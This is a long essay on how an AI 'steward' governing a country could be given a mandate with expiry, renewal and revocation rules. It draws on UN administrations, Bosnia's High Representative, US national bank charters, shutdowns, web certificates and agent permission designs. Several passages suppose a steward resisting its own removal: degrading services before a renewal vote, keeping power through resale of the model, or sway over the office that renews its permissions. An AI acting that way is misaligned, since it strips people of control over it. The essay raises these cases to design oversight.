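In 2013, the law professor John Ip compared expiry dates in several countries' counter-terrorism laws and found that some led to a real review and others did not. Canada had one of the more serious reviews. A 2001 law let judges compel people to answer questions about terrorism and let police arrest and briefly hold suspects to prevent an attack. Both powers were due to expire in early 2007 unless both houses of Parliament extended them. Committees of both houses studied the powers and recommended an extension, but the House of Commons, where the governing Conservatives held only a minority of seats, voted 159 to 124 against it. Parliament brought the powers back in 2013,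 after the Conservatives had won a majority, and gave them a new expiry date.

Britain's control orders were a much weaker case. From 2005 the home secretary could impose curfews and electronic tags on terrorism suspects without a trial. The power expired every year unless both houses approved an order extending it, and they did so every year until a new government replaced the system in 2011. After a short debate, members could accept or reject the power but not amend it. A member who thought the curfews too long had to choose between keeping them and letting the power lapse, as in Romer and Rosenthal's model.

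That restriction does not explain everything, since Canada's legislators faced the same simple choice and refused to renew. The more obvious difference is that the British government usually had enough votes, while the Canadian government did not. The chance to amend matters most when members of a governing majority have doubts, because they will seldom vote to end a power but may vote to narrow it. Similarly, hundreds of Harvard staff kept their Blue Cross plan but moved to a cheaper version of it.

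Amendments can also enlarge a power. When Congress renewed Section 702 in 2024, the House Intelligence Committee Democrats, who supported the renewal, counted more than 50 reforms that strengthened civil liberties and the FBI's compliance. Goitein points out that the same law vastly expanded the programme's potential reach by letting the government demand help from a far wider range of companies. Legislators also set the next expiry date. In 2003 Australia gave its intelligence agency special powers to question and detain people, and these powers were due to expire after three years. In 2006 its parliament renewed them for ten years, although the committee that had reviewed them recommended about five. A mandate could let parliament narrow a steward's powers or shorten its term in the renewal vote, but require a separate vote with a higher threshold to widen the powers or lengthen the term.

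## Cases of lapsed mandates and of mandates that could not be ended

Emergency powers are added to a government that people can still vote out. An AI steward would do much of the governing itself, so a closer parallel is the outside administrator, an official or organization that foreign states appoint to make laws for people who did not elect it. Diplomats have set up some of these administrations to lapse when their terms end and others to continue. The parallel fails in one important way, because the people under these administrations had no vote on ending them, whereas people under a steward presumably would.

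### Two United Nations administrations

In June 1999, after a NATO bombing campaign had forced Serbian troops out of Kosovo, the UN Security Council's *Resolution 1244* (1999) created a mission to run the territory for 12 months, "to continue thereafter unless the Security Council decides otherwise". In October, the UN Security Council's *Resolution 1272* (1999) created a mission to run East Timor, where militias had burned most of the towns after the population voted to leave Indonesia. That mission was set up until 31 January 2001, with no clause to continue it.

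The United Nations missions in East Timor and Kosovo both had the kind of power a steward might have. According to the United Nations press release *Unanimously Adopting Resolution 1272* (1999), the East Timor mission could exercise all legislative and executive authority and ran the courts. The head of the Kosovo mission claimed the same powers in the mission's first regulation.

A Security Council resolution needs nine of the 15 votes, and it fails if any of the five permanent members (the United States, Britain, France, Russia and China) votes against it. The effect of a veto depends on what happens if no resolution passes. One permanent member could override the other 14 members either to keep the Kosovo mission in place, by vetoing a resolution to close it, or to end the East Timor mission, by vetoing an extension.

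In February 1999, China ended a small UN force that guarded Macedonia's borders by vetoing its extension, a few weeks after Macedonia had recognized Taiwan. Less than four months later, the Security Council wrote the Kosovo clause, under which the UN mission there continues unless the Council decides otherwise. In 2009, Russia vetoed the extension of a UN observer mission in Georgia, in a dispute over whether Abkhazia was part of the country. Neither veto had much to do with how well the peacekeepers did their jobs. If several parties could each block the renewal of an AI steward's mandate, the mandate could also end over an unrelated dispute.

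In East Timor nobody vetoed an extension of the UN mission. The Council extended it by a year on the day it was due to expire, and in January 2002 extended it again, to 20 May, the day East Timor became independent. By then the East Timorese had elected an assembly, written a constitution and chosen a president. Four years after the handback, which had looked like a model of its kind, the new country's army and police fought each other, and about 150,000 people fled their homes. The UN sent another mission, which stayed until the end of 2012 and helped to police the country but did not govern it. A country that had let its AI steward's mandate lapse might also want the option of getting help without giving up its government.

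The Kosovo mission has continued for decades past its initial 12 months. In 2007 Western governments tried to replace it and gave up because Russia would have vetoed the resolution. Kosovo's parliament declared independence in February 2008, and the government took over most of the mission's work. The UN secretary-general cut the mission's staff without a vote and shifted its work to monitoring and mediation. The clause that once kept Russia and China from ending the mission now lets Russia block the United States, which has asked the Council to plan for closing it. Serbia and Russia want to keep the mission, partly because its presence supports their position that Kosovo is not a state.

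Default continuation preserved the mission's legal authority but not its power. By 2008 Kosovo had its own ministries, police and tax office, and the mission did not use force to stop them. People could escape an AI steward's mandate in the same way only if they had kept institutions able to do the steward's work and the steward let them.

South Africa kept control of South West Africa, now Namibia, for 24 years after its mandate to govern the territory was revoked. The League of Nations had granted the mandate after the First World War, with no expiry date and no clause on revocation, and the League itself dissolved in 1946. The UN General Assembly declared the mandate over in 1966, on the ground that South Africa had broken its terms. The International Court of Justice ruled in 1971 that South Africa's presence was illegal, but Namibia did not become independent until 1990. A steward's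 mandate should therefore say who may revoke it, and who inherits that right if the first body ceases to exist. But the delay in Namibia was due less to the mandate's drafting than to South Africa's military power and unwillingness to leave.

### Bosnia, with conditions but no date

The Dayton Agreement, which ended the Bosnian war in 1995, created the Office of the High Representative in Bosnia and Herzegovina. The High Representative holds the Bonn powers, which Xinhua's *International body fails to agree on new BiH High Representative* (2026) describes as authority to impose legislation and remove public officials. In 2004 Paddy Ashdown, then High Representative, dismissed about 60 officials in a single day. The Peace Implementation Council, a group of states and organizations, supervises the office through a steering board, which also chooses the High Representative.

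In 2006 the steering board decided to close the office in June 2007. It then postponed the closure by a year, and in early 2008 it replaced the date with five objectives and two conditions, known as 5+2. One objective is to settle who owns state property, and one condition is that the steering board itself judges the country ready.

Almost nineteen years later, the list is still unfinished. On 2 December 2026 the office's acting head, Louis Crishock, again called on Bosnia's parliament to pass a law on state property, as Dnevnik.ba's *Crishock* (2026) reports. Bosnian Serb leaders most want the office gone, but they oppose the kind of property law that would help to close it because they claim the property for their own part of the country. Politicians who want the office to stay have no reason to hurry either. If a steward's mandate ended only when people had met a list of conditions, anyone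 able to block one condition could keep the steward in office.

The office has no expiry date, but its authority is still not secure. Security Council Report's *May 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) notes that Russia and China want the office closed and did not recognize Christian Schmidt, who had led it since 2021, as High Representative. Western members of the Council have traditionally refused to set a closing date that is not tied to the 5+2 list. In February 2025 a Bosnian court sentenced Milorad Dodik, then the Bosnian Serb president, to a year in prison and a six-year ban from office for defying the High Representative's decisions. The next day the Bosnian Serb assembly barred the national courts and police from its territory. That October the assembly repealed several of its laws against the national institutions, and the United States, which had mediated, lifted its sanctions on Dodik.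 American diplomats announced that the United States was "no longer pursuing nation-building or heavy-handed international intervention".

The supervisors then disagreed about who should run the office. Schmidt announced his resignation in May 2026, under pressure from the Trump administration according to Glas Slavonije's *Vijeće sigurnosti UN-a produžilo mandat EUFOR-u, većina poduprla OHR* (2026). The United States wanted the Italian diplomat Antonio Zanardi Landi to succeed him. European members backed another candidate, who they thought would better represent the European Union's interests (Mavrak (2026), in *Upravni odbor PIC-a i dalje bez odluke o novom visokom predstavniku*). On 30 June the steering board made Schmidt's American deputy, Crishock, acting head until it could agree on a successor, which it aimed to do within two weeks (Federalna's *PIC imenovao Louisa J. Crishocka za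 vršioca dužnosti visokog predstavnika za BiH* (2026)). After two weeks, the ambassadors noted "without objections" that he would continue (Federalna's *Ambasadori UO PIC-a* (2026)). At the start of December there was still no successor (Federalna's *Počelo dvodnevno zasjedanje Upravnog odbora PIC-a* (2026)).

Under an open-ended mandate, the same dispute could arise each time the steward's developer had a new version ready. Some voters or governments would trust the old model and others the new one, and if the mandate did not say how to choose, the old model would stay by default.

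The EU's military force in Bosnia, by contrast, needs a new authorization from the Security Council every year. On 30 October 2026 the Council unanimously granted another 12 months (Xinhua's *UN Security Council renews authorization of EU-led stabilization force* (2026)). Russia and China can veto the renewal, and they have used that power against the High Representative. In 2021 they let the renewal pass only after its drafters removed a reference to the office. According to Security Council Report (2025), Council members have since apparently agreed during each year's renewal talks to hold the autumn debate on Bosnia without a briefing. The expiry date on the force's mandate thus gave opponents of the High Representative some influence over that office, whose own mandate has no expiry date. If a steward's mandate did not need annual approval but the budget for its data centres did, whoever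 could block the budget could bargain over the mandate.

Christopher Geidt, a member of the British House of Lords, proposes reconvening the body that supervises the office in Bosnia and using the existing mechanism "one last time to render itself obsolete", according to Sarajevo Times' *Bosnia and Herzegovina before the UN Security Council on October 30* (2026). He proposes neither leaving Bosnia immediately nor keeping the office indefinitely. The aim is hard to argue with, but the plan depends on agreement among supervisors who have failed for five months to agree on a name.

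### Lebanon, with a date but no conditions

The UN Interim Force in Lebanon has been deployed since 1978. The Security Council usually renewed its mandate for six months at a time until 2006 and for a year at a time after that. In August 2025, under pressure from the United States and Israel, the Council renewed it for what it said would be the last time. The mandate ends on 31 December 2026, and the force then has a year to withdraw.

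The Lebanese army was meant to take over in the south, but in March 2026 another war broke out between Israel and the militant group Hezbollah, and Israel now occupies large parts of the area. ABC News' *UN peacekeepers are preparing to leave southern Lebanon* (2026) reports that about 11,000 people remain in a few villages in the occupied zone and rely on UN convoys to reach the rest of the country. Lebanon wants the force to stay. The force's commander, Diodato Abagnara, said it was "very important to avoid a security vacuum", but the drawdown of his 7,500 peacekeepers begins on 1 January. France, the United States, Lebanon and Israel have made competing proposals for what should follow, according to Ya Libnan's *UN peacekeepers to exit Lebanon after nearly 50 years* (2026). On 20 November the Security Council expressed support for the mission without mentioning a replacement (Kossaify,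 *6 weeks before UNIFIL exits Lebanon, Security Council backs mission*, 2026).

The effect of the departure is uncertain. Israel calls the mission a failure because Hezbollah built up its weapons while the force was there. The peacekeepers reply that disarming Hezbollah was never their job and that they helped keep the area calm for 17 years before 2023. They did not stop either of the last two wars. Still, the Council fixed the end date 16 months in advance, based on an assumption about the Lebanese army that the war has undermined. Changing the date would take a resolution, which the United States could veto.

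A steward's mandate could avoid both problems by having an expiry date and a published list of what a handback requires. If the list were unfinished by then, people could vote for a short extension, perhaps of six months, limited to the unfinished functions. Each extension would need a new vote, whereas the office in Bosnia stays open until its conditions are met. East Timor's last extension, of less than four months, worked much like this.

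### How a veto was made to work the other way

The lifting of sanctions on Iran is an unusual case, because diplomats designed it to continue by default until somebody complained, and then to lapse by default. In 2015 Iran agreed to limit its nuclear programme, and in return the Security Council lifted the sanctions it had imposed since 2006. Western governments worried that if Iran broke the agreement, Russia or China would veto new sanctions. The negotiators therefore agreed on a three-step procedure, which became known as snapback.

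1. Any state that was party to the agreement could notify the Council that Iran was seriously failing to keep it.
2. The Council then had 30 days to adopt a resolution continuing the relief from sanctions.
3. If it adopted none, the old sanctions came back into force.

The vote was on continuing the sanctions relief, so a veto could only end it. Britain, France and Germany sent the notification on 28 August 2025. On 19 September the resolution to continue the relief got four votes, from Russia, China, Pakistan and Algeria, with nine against and two abstentions. A week later a Russian and Chinese proposal to delay the deadline by six months failed by the same margin, and the sanctions returned on 28 September. Russia and China could not stop this within the Council's rules, because even if 13 members had voted for relief, Britain or France alone could have vetoed it.

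A steward's mandate could use the same mechanism without the veto. The mandate would continue by default, but a formal complaint by any of several named bodies, such as the supreme court, the national audit office or a fifth of parliament, would end it after 30 days unless a majority voted to keep the steward. No vote would be needed without a complaint, and after a complaint, a government that favoured the steward could not keep it in place by refusing to schedule a vote. An unfounded complaint would cause little more than a month of uncertainty, since a majority could keep the steward.

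The Iranian case also shows how such a mechanism can go wrong. The United States tried to trigger it in 2020, two years after leaving the agreement, and nearly every other Council member held that it had lost the right to do so. The right to trigger snapback was itself due to expire on 18 October 2025, which pushed the Europeans to use it while they were still negotiating with Iran. After the sanctions returned, Russia, China and Iran called the step invalid and refused to recognize it. Because the sanctions returned without a vote, opponents found it easier to argue that they were not in force. If a steward's lapse were disputed in the same way, half the ministries could go on obeying the steward while the rest refused. A court would need to certify within days that a complaint was valid, and the steward should have no part in that decision.

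### Two national banks that lost their charters

American history has two clear cases in which an important national institution ended on its expiry date because nobody renewed it. Congress chartered the Bank of the United States in 1791 for 20 years. The Bank held the federal government's money, made loans to the government, and restrained other banks by presenting their paper notes for payment in gold and silver. In early 1811 the House of Representatives set aside the renewal bill by 65 votes to 64. The Senate split 17 to 17, and Vice President George Clinton broke the tie against the Bank.

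The number of state-chartered banks then rose from about 90 to about 250 in five years, and they issued far more notes. In 1814 most banks outside New England stopped exchanging their notes for gold and silver, and the Treasury had trouble borrowing money and moving it between regions. Much of the damage would have happened anyway, because the United States went to war with Britain in 1812, and the banks stopped payments just after the British had burned Washington. The war makes it impossible to tell how much harm the lapse did. But Congress evidently thought the country needed such a bank, because it chartered a second one in 1816, again for 20 years.

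President James Madison signed the new charter, although he had called the first bank unconstitutional in 1791. Drawing on his old argument for tacit assent, he had explained in 1815 that the matter was settled because all three branches of government had repeatedly accepted the first bank and there were signs that the public agreed.

The Second Bank's end depended much more clearly on the default. In 1832, four years before its charter expired, both houses voted to renew it. President Andrew Jackson vetoed the bill, and supporters fell well short of the two thirds they needed to override him. If the charter had continued until repealed, Jackson would have needed a repeal vote from a Congress that supported the Bank.

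The Bank's president, Nicholas Biddle, then tried to force a renewal. Jackson had begun to move the government's deposits to other banks, which gave Biddle some reason to reduce lending, but he cut it by more than the loss required. He wrote privately in early 1834 that only evidence of suffering would move Congress. Businesses failed, and merchants petitioned for relief. But people blamed the Bank, and that April the House voted against renewing its charter.

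Biddle's behaviour is a more worrying precedent for an AI steward than the lapse itself. An institution that controls something people need can make its own departure look disastrous. A steward could do this more subtly than Biddle did, for instance by letting maintenance slip in the year before a vote. It could also do so in good faith, by reducing its commitments before its mandate expires, as any careful manager would. Independent engineers and economists would have to measure how much of the hardship came from the approaching lapse and how much from the steward's choices.

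The Second Bank's federal charter ended in March 1836, and in 1837 a financial panic began a long period of hardship. Older histories blamed the panic on Jackson's campaign against the Bank. In *The Jacksonian Economy* (1969), Peter Temin argued instead that the main causes were flows of silver and decisions at the Bank of England. In 2002 Peter Rousseau put more of the blame on American policy, finding that federal transfers of money between states and a rule that buyers of public land pay in coin had together drained the reserves of New York's banks. Neither policy followed automatically from the lapse, although the Bank might have softened their effects. The United States then had no central bank until 1914 and went through panics in 1857, 1873, 1893 and 1907. The lapse could have been repaired in a few years, but it lasted 78 because opponents of a new bank now only had to prevent its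 creation.

### Funding gaps and automatic funding

The US government's annual budget comes closest to a mandate that lapses regularly. Congress has to pass funding for many agencies by 1 October each year, and without it they must stop all work except what protects life and property. The 2025 shutdown lasted 43 days, from 1 October to 12 November, longer than any before it. A majority of senators supported a bill that kept spending near existing levels, but they needed 60 votes to end debate. Most Democrats voted against ending it because they wanted to extend health insurance subsidies.

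More than a million federal employees went without pay during the shutdown, and roughly half of them had to keep working. The shutdown disrupted food aid for about 42 million people in November, and the government ordered airlines to cut flights because too few air traffic controllers were coming to work. In late October the Congressional Budget Office estimated that a six-week shutdown would permanently cost the economy about $11 billion, less than 0.05 percent of a year's output. The economy lost more than that during the shutdown but later regained most of the loss.

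The damage was limited because much of the government does not lapse and everybody knew that the closed agencies would reopen. Pensions continue under permanent laws, and the army keeps operating. A country that put every public function under one steward, with one expiry date, would lose these protections.

Until 1980 most agencies carried on during a funding gap and assumed that Congress would pay later. That year Attorney General Benjamin Civiletti concluded that the law required them to stop. Gaps had lasted between eight and 17 days in the late 1970s, but none lasted more than three from the early 1980s until 1995. The threat of a shutdown apparently made legislators act faster for a while. Then party leaders began to use shutdowns as leverage, and gaps lasted 21 days in 1995–96, 35 days in 2018–19 and 43 days in 2025. This is weak evidence, because there were few gaps and the parties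 grew further apart throughout, but it suggests that fear of a lapse may lose its effect once politicians have been through a few.

Several members of Congress have proposed replacing the lapse with automatic funding. Under a bill that Senator Rob Portman sponsored for years, the previous year's spending would continue if Congress failed to act, but it would fall by 1 percent after 120 days and by another 1 percent every 90 days after that. A bill by Senators James Lankford and Maggie Hassan would extend funding for 14 days at a time. During each extension, members could not use public money to travel, and neither house could take up most other business.

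Opponents reply that automatic funding rewards whoever prefers last year's budget, because they can wait. North Carolina, which has such a rule, gives this argument some support. After its governor vetoed the budget in 2019, the state ran for two years on the old one plus smaller bills. Schools stayed open, but the legislature and the governor never settled their disagreement.

Portman's cuts and the limits Lankford and Hassan propose for legislators are both meant to keep pressure on Congress without harming the public. The limits would suit a steward better. If parliament missed the renewal vote, the steward could keep running the power grid and the hospitals for 14 days at a time, and parliament could consider nothing else until it decided. Cutting the steward's authority by 1 percent would mean little, because it would be unclear which powers to cut.

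### Devices that bridge a gap

Automatic funding covers gaps in money. Constitutions and laws also have provisions to cover gaps in authority, but careless drafting can turn any of them into continuation by default.

**Holdover in office.** Members of the US Federal Election Commission, which enforces campaign finance law, serve six-year terms but may stay until a successor takes office. Ellen Weintraub's term ended in April 2007. Presidents of both parties left her in place, and she served until Donald Trump removed her in February 2025, almost 18 years later. Holdovers exist because an agency can otherwise run short of members. Members of the National Labor Relations Board, which settles disputes between employers and unions, must leave when their terms end. From 2008 to 2010 the Senate and the president could not agree on new members, which left the Board with two of its five. Those two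 decided nearly 600 cases before the Supreme Court ruled that they had lacked the power to do so.

Members of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, can stay after their terms end, but only for about 18 months. This rule falls between immediate lapse and indefinite continuation. An AI steward that kept its authority after its mandate expired would need a similar limit.

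**Caretaker government.** In many parliamentary systems, ministers who have lost an election or their majority stay on to handle current business but should not start anything new. Belgium had a caretaker government for 541 days after its June 2010 election, while parties from the Dutch-speaking and French-speaking regions argued over how to share power. Life went on fairly normally, partly because regional governments with full powers ran the schools and much else. But the caretakers' work grew, because new business becomes urgent if it waits long enough. By the spring of 2011 they had chaired meetings of the EU's ministers for six months, sent fighter jets to Libya and prepared a national budget. Parliament approved the Libyan operation and the budget. The parties agreed on a budget for the next government in November 2011, the day after a rating agency downgraded Belgium's debt.

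A caretaker steward would face the same problem, since almost any decision about an economy or a power grid becomes urgent within a year or two. If its mandate listed the caretaker powers in advance, anything outside the list would need a vote in parliament, which would at least make people notice how much the caretaker was doing.

Germany's 1949 constitution lets parliament remove a chancellor only by electing a successor with the votes of a majority of all its members. Its drafters were responding to the last years of the Weimar Republic, when parliament contained a majority that could bring down governments but could not form one. The rule prevents a power vacuum. Parliament has used it successfully only once, in 1982, when Helmut Kohl replaced Helmut Schmidt. In 1972 Rainer Barzel tried to replace Willy Brandt and fell two votes short. It later emerged that the East German secret police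 had bribed at least one member to withhold his vote, so a hostile government had helped to keep a chancellor in office.

Under this rule, people could revoke a steward's mandate only by choosing somebody else to govern. That is attractive where a gap of even a day would be dangerous, but it favours the steward when its opponents disagree about who should replace it. Suppose that 30 percent of voters want to keep the steward, 35 percent want an elected parliament with full powers, and 35 percent want a different AI. The steward would stay even though 70 percent want it gone, because neither alternative has a majority. This could happen without the steward doing anything to divide its opponents. A better version would hold two votes. People would first decide whether the steward should go. If they voted to remove it, a runoff between the leading alternatives would be certain to produce a winner,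 and the steward would keep its authority only for the weeks between the two votes.

**Scheduled wind-down.** The Second Bank's charter gave it two years after expiry to collect its debts and sell its property, but no right to do new business. Two weeks before the charter ended, its shareholders got a new one from Pennsylvania, which let the bank keep doing business under almost the same name, with Biddle still in charge. The federal government had ended its relationship with the Bank, but the organization kept its staff, buildings and customers. It also reissued the expired bank's notes until Congress prohibited this in 1838. It failed in 1841.

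A steward could in effect keep governing after its mandate expired if its developer sold the same model, with the same data, to provincial governments as an adviser whose advice officials always took. To end the steward's authority, a wind-down would have to bind the developer as well as the steward, and cover the model and its records under any name. Parliament could also reduce the steward's powers in stages, with officials taking over one function at a time while the steward was still there to answer questions. This would show early which functions people could not yet manage, but it would also give the steward's supporters a reason to ask for more time at every stage. Each postponement should therefore need its own vote and apply only to the function in question.

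## Expiring permissions in computer systems and AI agents

Computers give one another permission to do things, such as using a file or presenting themselves as a bank's website. Engineers either set an end date for each permission or let it last until somebody withdraws it, and they have decades of experience with both approaches. These permissions are much simpler than a mandate to govern, because a machine can often check whether the holder still qualifies. But both approaches fail in ways that a steward's mandate could too.

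### Leases

Suppose a file server holds a program that hundreds of workstations use. Each workstation keeps its own copy to save time, and the server must make sure none of them uses the old copy after a new version comes out. It could tell every workstation to stop, but if one doesn't respond, the server cannot tell whether it has crashed or lost its connection.

Gray and Cheriton (1989), in *Leases*, proposed a permission that ends on a timer:

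1. A workstation fetches the program, and the server grants it a lease of, say, 10 seconds.
2. During those 10 seconds the workstation can use its copy without asking.
3. After that, it has to renew the lease before it uses the copy again.
4. When somebody installs a new version, the server asks every leaseholder to approve. If one does not answer, the server waits until that lease runs out and then goes ahead.

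The server does not need to determine what happened to the silent workstation. Gray and Cheriton contrast this with the Andrew file system, in which a workstation's permission lasted until the server notified it of a change. If the notice could not be delivered, the server changed the file anyway, and the workstation might keep using the old version. A check every ten minutes limited how long this could last.

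A notice revoking a steward's mandate would also have to reach the operators of every port, bank and power station, and some might miss it or doubt that it was genuine. If the mandate had an expiry date, they would all have known the date for years.

Gray and Cheriton also worked out how long a lease should last. If a workstation reads files R times a second and the lease lasts t seconds, one renewal covers about 1 + Rt reads. Renewal traffic falls to 1/(1 + Rt) of what it would be if the workstation asked the server at every read. In the system they measured, R was 0.864, so a 10-second lease cut this traffic to about a tenth. The server's total traffic was then 4.5 percent higher than with leases that never expired. A one-minute lease would have cut renewal traffic to about 2 percent, but the server might have had to wait a minute for a crashed workstation.

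Longer mandates for a steward bring similar diminishing returns. Over 20 years, annual mandates require 20 votes, ten-year mandates require two, and a 20-year mandate requires one. Going from ten years to 20 removes only one vote but doubles how long people might have to wait for an unwanted steward's term to end.

A lease also ends safely if the grantor fails. A server that crashes may lose its record of the leases it granted, but if it has stored the longest term, it can wait that long after restarting before it changes anything, and by then every lease will have expired. If the League of Nations had put an end date on South Africa's mandate over Namibia, nobody would have needed to inherit the right to revoke it, though the end date would not have removed South Africa's army.

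Leases depend on accurate clocks. If the server's clock runs fast or the workstation's runs slow, the server may change a file while the workstation is still treating its lease as valid. The opposite errors only cause extra traffic. A careful design makes the holder stop slightly before the lease ends on the grantor's clock, which leaves a short gap when nobody holds the permission. A file server can wait out that gap, but an air defence system can't, so officers would need to be on duty already when a steward's mandate over air defence ended.

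### Web certificates

A web certificate is a signed statement that a cryptographic key belongs to a particular website. Organizations called certificate authorities issue certificates, and browsers check a site's certificate before treating the connection as secure. Anyone who steals the key can pose as the site for as long as browsers accept the certificate.

Every certificate has an expiry date, which the browser checks against the clock. The certificate authority that issued it can also revoke it early, either by adding it to a published list or by answering live queries from browsers through a protocol called OCSP. The live queries worked badly because, when the authority's server did not answer, the browser had to choose between blocking a site that was probably fine and accepting a certificate that might have been revoked. Most browsers accepted the certificate, treating silence as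 permission, much as Madison's doctrine of tacit assent does.

Site owners could ask browsers to require a fresh answer, but few did. Security researcher Scott Helme explains in *Let's Encrypt to End OCSP Support in 2025* that they did not want their sites to depend on a server they did not control. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that issues more certificates than any other authority, shut down its live query service on 6 August 2025 and kept only the published lists. Feisty Duck's *The Slow Death of OCSP* describes the industry as sidestepping the problem with certificates that expire quickly.

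In April 2025, the CA/Browser Forum, where certificate authorities and browser makers agree on common rules, voted to cut the maximum certificate lifetime from 398 days to 47 by 2029. The Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) explains that revocation works only if several parties act in time, and that authorities do not consistently revoke certificates even when the rules clearly require it, but it calls expiry dates and their enforcement "incredibly reliable".

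| Rule in force from | Longest lifetime | Certificates needed to cover ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 60 months | 2 |
| 2015 | 39 months | 4 |
| 2018 | 825 days | 5 |
| 2020 | 398 days | 10 |
| March 2026 | 200 days | 19 |
| March 2027 | 100 days | 37 |
| March 2029 | 47 days | 78 |

Twenty-five certificate authorities voted for the 2025 change, five abstained and none voted against it. All four browser makers were in favour. According to Ristić's *Certificate Lifetimes to Shrink to Just Forty-Seven Days* (2025), the authorities had refused to accept shorter lifetimes in 2020, and Apple imposed the 398-day limit anyway. Apple could do this because its browser checks certificates. An authority could still issue a longer-lasting certificate, but a site that used one would lose Apple's customers.

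A workstation that holds a lease checks the expiry date itself, so the system relies on the workstation to enforce it correctly. With a web certificate, the visitor's browser checks the date, and the site cannot extend the certificate itself. The second arrangement suits a steward better. Banks, grid operators and army officers should each check the mandate's expiry date against their own calendars, so that they do not have to ask the steward whether its mandate is still in force.

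The ballot also limits how old the evidence behind a certificate can be. Authorities may now issue a certificate based on a months-old check that the applicant controls the website. By 2029, that check must be no more than 10 days old. A steward's mandate could have a similar rule, so that parliament could not renew it based on an audit from the middle of the term.

### Outages after certificates expired

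Certificate expiry dates, which protect visitors, have also shut down services that people still wanted. At 4:30 in the morning on 6 December 2018, the British mobile network O2 lost its data services, according to the communications regulator Ofcom. The fault was in software from the Swedish supplier Ericsson. IT-Online's *Ericsson working to restore O2 services in the UK* (2018) reports Ericsson's initial finding that the main problem was an expired certificate. Daffron and Quantrill, writing for a Cambridge University research centre, say the outage lasted nearly 24 hours and affected 25 million O2 customers. ITPro's *O2 outage* gives 32 million, probably because it includes customers of smaller companies that use O2's network. The same fault affected networks in other countries, including Japan.

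The certificate was inside a supplier's product, and O2's customers had no way of knowing about it. Similarly, a steward's mandate might depend on a minor permission, such as a data-sharing agreement between two ministries, that lapses years before the mandate because nobody remembers to renew it.

In August 2025 the Bank of England reported five disruptions in a year to the system that settles large payments between banks, and named an expired certificate among the causes (MLex's *BOE reports five disruptions to its high-value payments system RTGS* (2025)). Most of the disruptions lasted less than an hour. Estimates of how common such failures are come mainly from companies that sell ways to prevent them. Encryption Consulting cites a 2025 survey by DigiCert in which 45 percent of companies reported certificate-related downtime in the past year, and another by CyberArk in which 72 percent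 of organizations reported at least one outage. The gap between these figures is a good reason to treat both as rough.

Revocation can also be disruptive. CESNET's *Information on HARICA Incidents*, a notice from the Czech academic network, told administrators that the certificate authority HARICA would revoke nearly four months' worth of server certificates on 25 July 2026 because it had broken its own issuing policy. Browsers might then reject any site whose certificate had not been replaced. Expiry dates are at least known in advance, and they fall on different days for different sites.

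Engineers prevent most lapses by having software renew permissions early. Let's Encrypt expects sites to renew a 90-day certificate at around day 60, which leaves 30 days to fix any failure. On 8 May 2026 it stopped issuing certificates for almost two and a half hours because of a technical problem, but certificates already in use kept working (VPN Central's *Let's Encrypt Restores Certificate Issuance After Cross-Signed Root Incident*). Shorter certificate lifetimes will leave less time to fix failures. Hoffman-Andrews (2026), in *Shorter Certificate Lifetimes and Rate Limits*, expects sites to renew a 45-day certificate at around day 30, which leaves 15 days.

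If a ten-year mandate followed the same proportions, the renewal vote would come in the seventh year. Parliament would then have more than three years to correct a missed vote or prepare a handback. The UN Security Council, by contrast, extended its East Timor mission on the day it was due to expire. But a steward that lost the vote would keep governing for those three years, and might use them as Nicholas Biddle used the Second Bank's last years. A vote one year before expiry is probably a better compromise if officials have already rehearsed the handback.

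Automatic renewal is harder to copy. Let's Encrypt chose a 90-day certificate lifetime in 2015 because it was short enough to encourage automation but long enough for people to renew by hand, according to its *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans*. It became comfortable with shorter lifetimes once automation was common. It now also offers certificates that last just over six days, though *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available* says these are optional and that Let's Encrypt has no plan to make them the default. The six-day certificates leave out revocation addresses because they expire so soon.

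Automation works here because renewal depends on whether the applicant still controls the website, which software can check. Software cannot check whether a steward still deserves to govern, so if parliament automated the renewal of the steward's mandate, the mandate would in effect continue by default.

### Time-limited permissions for AI agents

AI agents are programs that use an AI model to plan a task and carry it out with tools such as email, databases and payment systems. They often pass parts of the work to other agents. In 2026, engineers published several designs for limiting what agents can do, and expiry dates are central to many of them.

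Tallam (2026) proposes the strictest version in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, where every permission has a finite time limit. An agent that passes on a permission can narrow or shorten it, but never widen or extend it. For example, an agent that may read and edit customer records until 31 December can let another agent read them until 30 November. The system rejects any attempt to let the second agent delete records or read them in January. Before each action, the system removes expired permissions and allows only what the person who started the chain and every agent in it were entitled to do.

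Tallam's design has no open-ended permissions. Somebody has to renew a long-running agent's authority at intervals, and each renewal goes into a record auditors can inspect. The limits on delegation held every time in tests of the decision-making component, but Tallam leaves a full test with working agents for later. The design controls only what agents do, so it would not correct an agent's bad motives.

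Under the rule against extending a permission, a steward on the last day of its mandate could not give a subordinate system 20 years' control of the ports, because the steward's own authority would end at midnight. The rule would not stop anyone else from granting new authority, as Pennsylvania did when it rechartered the Second Bank. It would also make all the subordinate systems stop together, so the handback would have to cover everything they were doing.

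*The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) adds a rule that the combined budgets an agent gives to others cannot exceed what remains of its own. Without this rule, a steward with 100 million dollars left could promise 100 million to each of ten agencies.

*Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) separates long-term authority from the power to act. A person signs a long-lasting grant with a fixed end date, but the grant only allows the system to issue short-lived permissions, one for each round of work. A steward could similarly have a ten-year mandate, with an independent office issuing weekly permissions only if the steward had published its records and obeyed every court order. If people voted to remove the steward in its fourth year, the office would stop issuing permissions, and the steward's access would end within a week, even in places that news of the vote had not reached.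 This makes revocation reliable only if the steward has no influence over the office.

It matters who approves short permissions, because a steward that used 10,000 agents with hourly permissions would need 240,000 renewals a day, more than any committee could read. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, warns that asking people to reauthorize too often tires them, makes approval mechanical and leads them to grant broad "remember my approval" permissions. If people are asked too rarely, though, agents act on permissions that no longer fit the task. This is a judgement from a review that did not measure how many requests are too many, but it fits El Salvador's 57 extensions of its state of exception.

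The broad grants are the more serious danger. People who tire of frequent renewal votes may use one to abolish the rest, and the mandate could then continue by default with their consent. Surapani and colleagues suggest asking people only about actions with serious consequences, such as payments and deletions, and letting software handle the rest. They also want each request to show what the agent intends to do and which sources influenced it, and to let the person approve, refuse, narrow or edit the action. For a steward, this would mean a few well-prepared votes on major powers, with routine software checks in between.

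### Work already under way

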